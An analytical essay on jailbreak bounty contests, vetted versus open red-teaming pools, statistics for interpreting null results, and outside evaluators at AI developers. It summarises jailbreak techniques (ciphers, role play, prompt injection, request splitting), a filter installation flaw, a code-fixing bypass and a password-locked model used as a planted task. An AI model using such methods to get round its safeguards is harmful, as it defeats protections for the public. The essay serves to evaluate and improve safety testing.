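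Even if the two contests had been identical, one discovery against none would prove little. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance that a contest lasting *t* hours finds none is

e^(−*t*/3700).

A closed pool exactly as good as the crowd could easily have found no universal jailbreak. The chance of that is 44% for 3,000 hours, the figure Anthropic uses as a floor for the closed contest. It is 28% for Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours and 13% at the top of the interval. The crowd's rate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single event. The demo's result is compatible with anything from one universal jailbreak per 660 hours to one per 146,000.

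Luck is a less likely explanation when all four entrants who passed every question are counted. At a rate of four successes per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour contest would produce none only 4% of the time. In the closed contest, no single report answered all ten questions, and at the stricter standard no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. The gap is probably not due to luck, but the prototype's strictness could explain it without any difference between the people in the two contests.

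The closed contest also came closer to producing a universal jailbreak than its headline result suggests. One report at first appeared to describe one, but Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filter. The mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text, each about a word or less) after the filter had flagged the answer. They excluded the report because it revealed no weakness in the classifiers. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but the report should count when judging the contestants, since a real attacker would also have used the mistake. With that report included, each contest produced one method that beat the whole system.

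The demo's entrants also brought no obviously new ideas. Their most successful strategies were ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text the model reads). Contestants in 2024 had tried close variants of all four. The demo's entrants may have combined them more cleverly, but Anthropic's descriptions are too general to show whether they did.

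### The demo's winners

Anthropic named the people who passed all eight questions. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, found the universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every question, Hunter Senft-Grupp had the borderline case, and Andres Aldana also passed them all. Neither Anthropic nor HackerOne gave their occupations or said whether any of them had applied in 2024. The results therefore do not show that any winner was an outsider, meaning someone whom screening would have rejected.

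The 2024 screen would probably have admitted some of the five, since it took about half of all applicants, newcomers included. If each had an independent 50% chance of admission, there was a 3% chance that all five would be rejected and a 25% chance that both members of the winning team would get in. The pair may have needed each other. Asanova told HackerOne that the challenge had shown the value of collaboration. Anthropic's current terms forbid participants to reveal who else is taking part, so two strangers would struggle to team up inside its closed programme.

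Having to apply may have been a bigger obstacle than the marking. In 2024, contestants had to apply by mid-August and wait until autumn for a reply, whereas anyone could start the demo the same evening. People who start out of curiosity and discover they are good at it are unlikely to apply months ahead, so changing the pass mark would not bring them in.

### What the closed pool found later

Anthropic's later rounds are stronger evidence of what vetted people can do than the demo is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes bounty testing of four successive filter systems. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the participants' eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

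| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, at half detail |
| One filter that reads the answer alongside the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, at half detail |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at close to full detail |
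| Production system, which first checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None at half detail |

The system in the first row guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model Anthropic used in its closed round of May 2025. Anthropic's bounty was invitation-only then, so the four universal jailbreaks presumably came from vetted participants, who reported needing 27 hours on average to find them. This weakens the idea that the 2024 contest failed because its pool lacked some talent that only the public has, since a closed pool also broke a filter when it was mild enough to sell.

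The falling numbers further down surely reflect some improvement in the filters, but the counts are small. If the production system were no better than the one before it, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest system, they would have found at most one 12% of the time, and about a third of the time nobody would have found a universal jailbreak.

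For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal methods and less for narrow ones, replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes. It also stopped giving out general credits for its models, partly to prevent misuse of the platform. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, they left out users whose requests the filters rarely refused, because those users, though admitted, might have been using the programme for something other than testing.

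A footnote in the same paper contains the clearest case of a vetted pool missing something. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak at close to full detail for the third system, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts, though elsewhere they thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions. If the experts came from bodies like these, they had more credentials and resources than the vetted pool. The miss is at least as good a reason for deeper testing by professionals as for admitting unvetted participants.

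Jailbreaks differ in how much they weaken the model, but totals like these count them all equally. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A contestant can therefore beat the filters but be left with a much less capable model, so a pool that finds fewer jailbreaks may be missing less than the count suggests.

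Outsiders also find things that no contest was designed to find. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security flaws but agreed to fix the same code, and researchers turned the fixes into test scripts by hand. Anthropic called the method narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said the model had worked as intended. The programmer Simon Willison collected statements about the incident on his weblog.

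Anthropic's closed contest would not have counted this report, because it covers biology and pays for universal jailbreaks. Whether the contest would have missed something important depends on whether Moussouris or the government was right about the danger, and adding contestants would not have settled that.

### Palisade's open hacking competitions

None of these contests asked people to get the best possible performance from a model. The nearest open examples are Palisade Research's two capture-the-flag competitions in March 2025, in which teams solved security puzzles to recover a hidden string of text. Petrov and Volkov let teams enter AI agents, which work through the puzzles without human help, alongside human players.

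The first event, run with the training company Hack The Box, lasted 48 hours and had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one puzzle. Six AI teams entered seven agents, four of which solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best agent, CAI, came 20th overall.

Palisade's own entry came 21st. It was Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding assistant, with prompts written for hacking puzzles, and it solved the same 19. The outsiders therefore equalled the organiser, though with 19 out of 20 solved they had little room to beat it.

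The event did expose a poor estimate. Petrov and Volkov had used an older Palisade agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the puzzles, but that agent solved 14 on the day. An organiser that tested only its first agent would have missed a good deal, though Palisade's second agent would have corrected the estimate without outside help.

The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, better supports open entry. It attracted 8,129 human teams and had 62 puzzles. CAI solved 20 of them and finished 859th, while the best of Palisade's three agents solved five. An organiser relying on its own result would have put the AI's success rate at 8%, but an outside team using its own tools reached 32%. About two thirds of the puzzles required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not built its software to do. Palisade knew this, so it was unlikely to have taken its own score at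 face value. A developer might well have a similar gap in its tools without knowing it.

Petrov and Volkov claim only that open elicitation may be an "effective complement" to in-house work, and they cite the $7,500 prize pool as a sign that it can be cheap. The prizes greatly understate the cost. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours on their agent, and *CAI* (2025) reports that they won $750 for coming first among the AI teams, or $1.50 an hour. Another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and also solved 19 puzzles in the first event.

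The startup that made CAI had a product to promote, and a public leaderboard gave it publicity that money did not. A closed contest with an NDA removes that reward, so an organiser that wanted 500 hours of work on a secret biology task would probably have to pay close to a professional wage.

AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so Palisade's scores are a poor guide to what today's agents can do. Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions for humans during 2025, and it often placed in the top quarter, though behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. The comparison between teams using similar models may be more relevant today. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live event by researchers at William & Mary and IBM, found that players' poor prompting and missing context often limited results more than the model's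 reasoning did, which suggests that the person prompting the model still mattered.

Outsiders may add less with each new model. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They conclude that the systems of April 2026 put hacking abilities within much wider reach than the language models of 2025, even for people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people given AI help struggled and showed no statistically significant gain. If ordinary users can now draw out most of a model's abilities on ordinary tasks, a crowd has less left to find there. It would be useful mainly on the hardest tasks, where a novice's failure is the weakest evidence of what the model can do.

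### Studies of open innovation contests and bug bounties

Researchers have studied open contests for longer in fields where the questions did not need to be secret. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely they were to win. Women, whom the paper describes as in the outer circle of the scientific establishment, did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation is that people on the margins bring approaches that specialists in the field do not use.

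This is the best evidence that requiring credentials in the relevant subject can be a mistake, but it does not favour amateurs, because the successful outsiders were scientists from other fields. A developer could get much of the benefit by vetting physicists and chemists along with virologists.

The solvers also chose their own problems. A scientist who reads a problem from a distant field will usually submit something only after having an idea, so the result covers only outsiders who came forward, not ones picked at random. Seeing the problem prompts them to come forward, so if a closed contest reveals its questions only after vetting, people with the missing insight have no way of knowing that they should apply. An organiser could attract some of them by publishing a harmless description of the kind of difficulty involved, though this might not work.

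Companies on InnoCentive judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. A developer can adopt this practice without risk by grading jailbreaks blind once contestants have been admitted, and it could grade a skill test in the application the same way.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied how many people to admit, using data from 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve software problems. Adding competitors lowered everyone's effort but raised the chance that somebody would produce an exceptional solution. The loss of effort was the larger effect for problems with little uncertainty about how to solve them, while the extra competitors improved the best result for highly uncertain problems.

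By that finding, a contest to break a filter with known weaknesses should be small, and a full-capability contest, which searches for an ability nobody has yet seen, should be large. The full-capability contest is also the more dangerous one to open, so the study most strongly supports wide entry where the hazard is greatest. However, TopCoder's programmers competed in rooms of about 20, and the effect of going from ten rivals to 20 may not resemble the effect of going from 30 to 3,000.

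Private and public bug bounties seem to be the closest comparison between vetted participants and outsiders, but their raw totals are misleading because companies commonly open a programme to invited researchers first and to the public later, after fixing the easy flaws. The public programme may then find less per person because fewer flaws are left.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. Researchers who had already found flaws in a programme found it increasingly hard to find more, and had an incentive to switch to a newly launched one. For a closed contest that runs all year, this suggests that replacing participants matters as well as the size of the pool. A fixed group of 50 will find fewer and fewer new flaws, even if every member is excellent. The developer could bring in 50 new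 vetted people every few months, which would add new perspectives without showing the questions to unvetted people.

These findings apply better to jailbreaking than to biology. Testers can see within seconds whether a jailbreak works, much as they can with a program, so a stranger's odd idea is easy to try. An organiser that cannot quickly check unusual biological answers gains little from more of them.

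### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody has tested what people rejected by the screen would find if they were let in. A developer could do this safely with a harmless stand-in such as the mustard-recipe filter. Applicants would fill in the usual form, and staff would score it as if for a real closed contest. The developer would then admit every applicant and keep the scores sealed until the end. All entrants would face the same model, questions, grader, prizes and time limit, which would remove the differences that spoil the comparison between Anthropic's two contests.

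The main result would be the number of distinct methods found only by participants whom vetting would have rejected. The developer should also log each participant's hours to tell whether that group was less able or less interested.

The experiment will be informative only if the filter is fairly easy to break. The developer needs about 68 discoveries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one group finds jailbreaks twice as often per hour as the other. If the better group found only one per 3,700 hours, as in the demo, each group would have to work for about 168,000 hours. If the better group found one every 100 hours, each group would need about 4,500 hours, which is close to the total effort in Anthropic's 2024 contest.

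A second comparison would test the effect that Boudreau and colleagues found. The developer could randomly assign entrants to contests of 30 or 300 people with the same prize, and see whether entrants in the smaller contests work harder and whether their best result is worse. This requires no information about entrants' backgrounds.

Anthropic could begin to check whether applicants' scores and experience predict their results without running a new contest. It has the 2024 applicants' scores and self-rated experience, and a record of what each participant achieved. Sharma and colleagues published the scores and the results but did not relate them. If the newcomers did as well per hour as the full-time bounty hunters, that would be a reason to stop asking for a track record. The comparison would understate what the screen can do, since the lowest scorers were never admitted, but it would take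 only an afternoon.

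## What a vetted pool can prove about the developer's own testing

If a developer runs a full-capability contest with a vetted pool and nobody gets more out of the model than the developer's own staff did, the developer will want to present this null result as evidence that its testing was thorough. Outsiders have to decide how much to believe that claim without seeing the questions or hearing from the contestants.

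### A claim that a contest can refute

No contest can show directly that elicitation was adequate, because that standard refers to effort nobody has made yet. But a contest can test a narrower claim, that no participant beat the developer's best result by more than a margin fixed beforehand. If *B* is the developer's best score, *d* the margin and *x* the highest score that any participant achieves, the claim is

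*x* ≤ *B* + *d*.

Claims this definite are rare in AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about losing control of AI systems, which is harder to measure, but her complaint also applies to what developers say about elicitation.

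The developer has to commit to *B* before the contest starts. Otherwise it can say afterward that its staff already knew the winner's method. It could give the score and the methods behind it to an outside evaluator, or publish a cryptographic hash of a document that records them. A hash is a short code computed from the document. It hides the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

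The margin has to allow for luck, because a language model answers the same prompt differently each time. Suppose that the staff's method works 40% of the time, and that 30 contestants rediscover it and get 50 scored attempts each. Each contestant then has a 5.7% chance of scoring above 50%, and there is an 83% chance that at least one does. With a margin of ten points, the contest would probably appear to refute a correct estimate. The organiser can prevent this by running the winning method again on fresh attempts. Over 200 new attempts, a method that works 40% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of scoring above 50%.

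The developer should also decide in advance how much effort counts as reasonable. Otherwise, if a contestant wins after 500 hours of work, as much as CAI's makers put into their agent, the developer may be tempted to object that no real attacker would work that long, though a weapons programme certainly would.

One verified success refutes the claim. It makes no difference who the winner was or how the developer chose the pool, since the organiser can run the winning method and see what it does. A null result gives the organiser nothing to run again, and its weight depends on how likely the pool was to succeed. Let *q* be the chance, before the contest, that the staff missed something worth more than the margin, and let *w* be the chance that the pool would find it if it exists. After a null result, the chance that the staff missed something is

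*q*(1 − *w*) / (*q*(1 − *w*) + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 30% and the pool would find four out of five such omissions, a null result lowers the chance of an omission to 8%. If the pool would find only one in five, the chance falls only to 26%, so the null result is weak evidence.

### What the size of the pool rules out

Pool size alone supports a limited conclusion. If each of *n* participants has the same chance *p* of success and they work independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is high, a null result is unlikely. It has less than a 5% chance of happening if *p* is above

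1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of the *n* participants in a large pool succeeds, the organiser can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per person is below roughly 3/*n*.

| Participants, none successful | Success rate is below | Successes still possible among 1,000 similar people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 183 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 405 | 0.7% | 7 |

The last column matters most for a product with millions of users. Anthropic's 2024 contest had 183 active participants, and that many failures would still be compatible with 16 successes among the next 1,000 similar people. To bring the bound below one in a million, the organiser would need about three million participants, all of them failing.

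When participants differ in ability, the bound applies to their average, which can be low even if a few people would almost certainly succeed. If one person in 100 were sure to succeed, a pool of 183 would have a 16% chance of including no such person. Teamwork also reduces the effective *n*. For 60 people in 20 teams whose members share ideas, *n* is closer to 20 than to 60, and at *n* = 20 the bound is 13.9% instead of 4.9%.

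The organiser can make a similar calculation with hours. Anthropic's contestants spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries occur at a steady rate, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than one per 1,576 hours. Ten people working full time would work that many hours in a month.

All these figures hold only for people like those in the pool, working under the same conditions. A null result from hobbyists with a chatbot does not cover virologists, let alone a state laboratory. If the contest rules out extra training of the model, the result does not cover anyone who has a copy and can train it. The Alignment Research Center, from which the evaluator METR grew, acknowledged these limits when it tested GPT-4 before release. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that a reliable judgment would require tests of the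 final version and the chance to do its own extra training.

### Planted tasks

An organiser can measure a pool's ability by planting tasks for which the organiser already knows a method that beats the stated baseline, without telling contestants which tasks these are. If the pool finds such a method, the organiser has direct evidence that it can do the kind of work the contest requires. If it does not, a null result on the real tasks means little. Software engineers use a similar technique called error seeding, in which they put known faults into a program and count how many the testers catch.

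Developers already have material for planted tasks, because their staff improve on their own early results. An organiser could give contestants an early score to beat when its staff have already reached a higher one but not yet published it. It could also train a copy of the model to do badly at some harmless skill unless the prompt contains a password, then ask contestants to recover the skill without the password.

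A single planted task cannot give a reliable estimate of the pool's detection rate. Even if the pool finds the better method on eight of ten planted tasks, its true detection rate probably lies between 49% and 94%. In the earlier example, the staff had a 30% chance of having missed something. A null result on the real tasks would then lower that chance to between 2.5% and 18%.

The organiser should tell contestants that some tasks have known answers, without saying which, and pay the usual prize for them. At $25,000 a task, eight correct answers would cost $200,000. That is a lot to spend on checking how well the contest works, although smaller prizes on every task would reduce it.

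The pool probably succeeds more often on planted tasks than it would at finding methods the staff missed. Somebody at the developer thought of every planted method, so contestants who think like the staff are likely to think of it too. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by developing the planted methods without the staff's help, but would need a good deal of time and the same access to the model as the staff.

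### Comparing two teams

If two teams test a model separately, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many methods both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 12 methods of getting more out of a model and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's methods. If it also found half of all the methods that exist, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different methods, so about four remain unfound. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* methods with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

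The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. A rough 95% range for the total runs from the 16 methods already found to about 25.

A worse problem is that the estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose 40 methods exist, but 20 of them would occur only to people with a background that neither team has. Searching among the other 20, the teams could easily find 12 and 10 methods, with six in common. The formula still gives a total of 20, which implies that four methods remain unfound, when the real number is 24. The estimate is too high when the teams divide up the work. If they again find 12 and 10 methods, but one team concentrates on prompts and the other on extra training, they may have only two in common, and the formula then gives 60.

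The organiser also has to decide when two methods count as the same. Broad categories increase the overlap between teams and make the search look more complete, so whoever groups the methods should not know which team sent them. Even a good count of the missing methods doesn't show how much they would raise the model's score. Four missing methods might each add a point, or one of them might double the score.

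The developer's own staff can be one of the teams. Suppose the staff submit a list of 12 methods before the contest, and the pool then finds 10, of which 6 are on the list. The staff had covered only 60% of what the pool found. The developer learns this even if none of the pool's four new methods beats the margin, so the comparison is useful after a null result. To make the comparison, the organiser has to collect every method that improved the model's performance, not just the winning ones, and pay something for them.

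### What participants cannot say

Outsiders rely on the developer to report all these figures honestly. In most studies, a participant who saw something different could dispute the report publicly. Under an NDA like Anthropic's, a contestant would need the developer's permission to complain in public that the questions were too narrow or that a good answer was rejected. The NDA also hurts an honest developer, because contestants who thought the contest excellent would be its best witnesses, and they could not confirm its account either.

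Without an NDA, participants' silence would be some evidence that the contest was sound. Suppose a contest with 30 participants was badly flawed and each had an independent 20% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that nobody would speak is about 0.1%. If an NDA cut each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that nobody would speak would rise to 74%, and outsiders could infer very little from the silence.

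A narrower agreement could cover the questions, answers and methods but leave participants free to say whether the developer's published account is accurate. Organisations that evaluate AI companies from the inside already have terms closer to this. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October 2026 that METR, a non-profit, can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions as long as METR doesn't reveal the withheld information. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Under its agreement with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Contestants could choose a representative with similar rights.

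Redactions make a report harder to check even when the evaluator can object to them. A METR analysis published in November 2026, based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions prevented more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a contest on weapons, the developer would have a stronger reason to redact, and the contestants would probably have less power to object.

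### Who refuses to sign

Refusals leave little public trace, because someone who dislikes the terms can just not apply. Anthropic's account of its 2024 contest includes how many people it invited and how many became active, but not how many of the rest stayed away because of the terms. The best-known refusal at an AI developer concerned employment rather than a contest. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much to be able to speak, but people who refuse to enter a contest give up far less, so milder objections would be enough to keep them out.

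Academics who need to publish have a reason to refuse to sign, as do security researchers who build their reputations on public write-ups and people who share jailbreaks openly on principle. People who distrust the developer may also stay away, although they may be the keenest to prove it wrong. The bound from a null result then covers only people like those who were willing to sign.

Participants who do sign may say less than the agreement allows. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Contestants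 don't work for the developer, but they could lose their accounts, later invitations and future prize money.

### A pool that the developer picks and pays

In their paper on OpenAI's use of outside testers, Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent assessment increases trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. A closed contest loses part of that benefit because the developer chooses and pays the contestants, sets the questions and judges the answers.

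Payment is probably the least serious of these problems. A contestant who earns money only by beating the developer has a strong incentive to try, whereas a consultant on a fixed fee may hold back for fear of losing the next contract. Selection matters more, because a developer could choose a weak pool, deliberately or out of habit, and outsiders could not tell its null result from a strong pool's. Judging matters too, because Anthropic awards its bounties at its sole discretion, and any entry it rejects as insufficiently detailed counts towards the null result.

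According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A professional bounty hunter who earned most of their income from Anthropic's contests would not meet this standard.

Anthropic has found the standard hard to meet in its own arrangements with evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against having other significant business with the companies they assess.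 METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, but it does accept free access and computing credits from the companies.

A contest organiser could let an outside body choose half of the pool and report that half's results separately. If the outside body's contestants did no better than the developer's, outsiders would have less reason to suspect that the developer had chosen weak contestants. The outside body would need its own list of capable people. METR or SecureBio might have one, but a government department might not.

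### What a developer can publish safely

Most of what outsiders need to judge a null result contains no dangerous information.

| What to publish | What outsiders can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Selection criteria, and who applied them | Which other people resemble the pool |
| Numbers of applicants, invitations, refusals to sign and active participants | The value of *n* to use in the bound |
| Hours worked, by participant | Whether the effort matched that of a serious attacker |
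| Model version, dates, safeguards, tools and any extra training | The conditions to which the result applies |
| Baseline, margin, grading rules and number of rejected claims | Whether a real success could have gone uncounted |
| Spread of scores, as percentages of the baseline | How close the pool came |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which model versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced decisions. Their list does not mention the hours spent testing or the full range of results, which matter most after a null result.

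If a developer announces only that nobody beat its staff's result, readers can't tell whether the pool was strong enough to test that result. Two contests with 30 participants each could both end without a winner. In one, ten people might score between 90% and 100% of the staff's baseline using different methods, which would suggest that the pool was at least as good as the staff at most of the work and that the model may have little capability left to find. In the other, the best entry might reach only 55%, which would mean that the pool was too weak to test whether the model could do better.

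The developer should report scores without linking them to particular tasks, because an attacker who learned of a near miss on a named task would know where to concentrate. It should also avoid giving the absolute score on a dangerous task.

A developer that has to withhold evidence can still say which conclusions depend on it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assesses part of an Anthropic risk report and tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. It also lists that evidence, which includes a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

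### Evaluators inside the company

Contestants test the developer's elicitation from outside, by trying to beat it. Someone with access to the developer's records could check it directly. They could see how many hours the staff spent, which methods the staff abandoned, and whether the work stopped as soon as the results looked reassuring. They could also question the staff.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are members of outside organisations working within an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they should be able to watch models in training, speak to staff and identify blind spots. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they may see or how they should report it.

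By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, though it can require narrow redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the six are bound by contract and kept separate from METR's other staff, so METR's wider expertise may be of limited help to them.

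METR's November analysis, which Anthropic says was separate from this arrangement, is an example of what such access can achieve. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR corrected the company's published account without having to outperform its staff, which a contest could not have done. But the finding concerned the speed of AI research, and nobody has published a comparable check on a developer's elicitation of biological abilities.

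The terms are weaker for biology. Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with SecureBio, the biosecurity specialist, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which examines AI evaluations) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). They will assess whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its monitoring would catch them if they did not. METR will run elicitation experiments, but these are meant to bring out misbehaviour in a single training run. None of the four is assigned to check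 whether OpenAI underestimated a model's ability to help with weapons.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's closed contest | A model, its filters and a set of questions | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what an internal risk team sees | METR, with redactions it can challenge |
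| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, with redactions whose effects it can explain |

Critics argue that OpenAI's version falls short of the access it promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that the assessors had narrow remits, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

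These limits matter for checking elicitation because the people most likely to know that a team cut its testing short are its own members, and they have reason not to admit it in a conversation that the company has to approve.

Even with full access, evaluators can vouch only for what they had time to examine, which is also the weakness of a null result. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubted that six people could audit a leading AI company. He said that in large security audits, two auditors make real findings in the areas they reach but offer little assurance about the rest. Embedded evaluators could still make a contest more credible by holding the sealed baseline, writing the planted tasks and hearing contestants' complaints, all of which take less time than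 auditing a whole company.

### Government institutes

Government testers do not depend on the developer for their income, and some can handle weapons secrets that a company could not lawfully share with a contestant. Those who can are able to compare a model's answers with what weapons experts know, which is difficult for any pool of volunteers.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

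Companies entered these agreements voluntarily, so an institute that embarrassed one might have trouble getting access to its next model. Government testers also have their own secrecy rules. If an institute found that a developer had badly underestimated a model's ability to help with a weapon, it would have good reason to tell only the developer. It could still publish its verdict on the developer's testing without the evidence, but readers would then have to take the institute's word instead of the company's.

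### Legal and voluntary rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed rules on outside testing. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code.

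Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer should be similarly cautious about a null result from a weak pool.

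The code also calls for signatories to match their elicitation to the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, which is close to the standard that a full-capability contest would test. A closed contest might provide evidence of whether a company meets this standard, but it probably would not satisfy the rule on external evaluators by itself. The company would have to show that the contestants were qualified and independent, which is difficult if it chose them privately and forbade them to discuss the contest.

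American rules are looser. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must describe their use of outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary.

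Companies had promised little voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, the obvious people to check whether a team had recorded its best result before a contest and reported the outcome in full.

Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that outside testing needs to be paired with thresholds set by someone other than the developer. For a closed contest, that would mean an outside body choosing the margin and the smallest acceptable pool. Neither the EU code nor the California law sets either, so a developer that runs a contest can decide for itself what counts as proof that its staff missed something.
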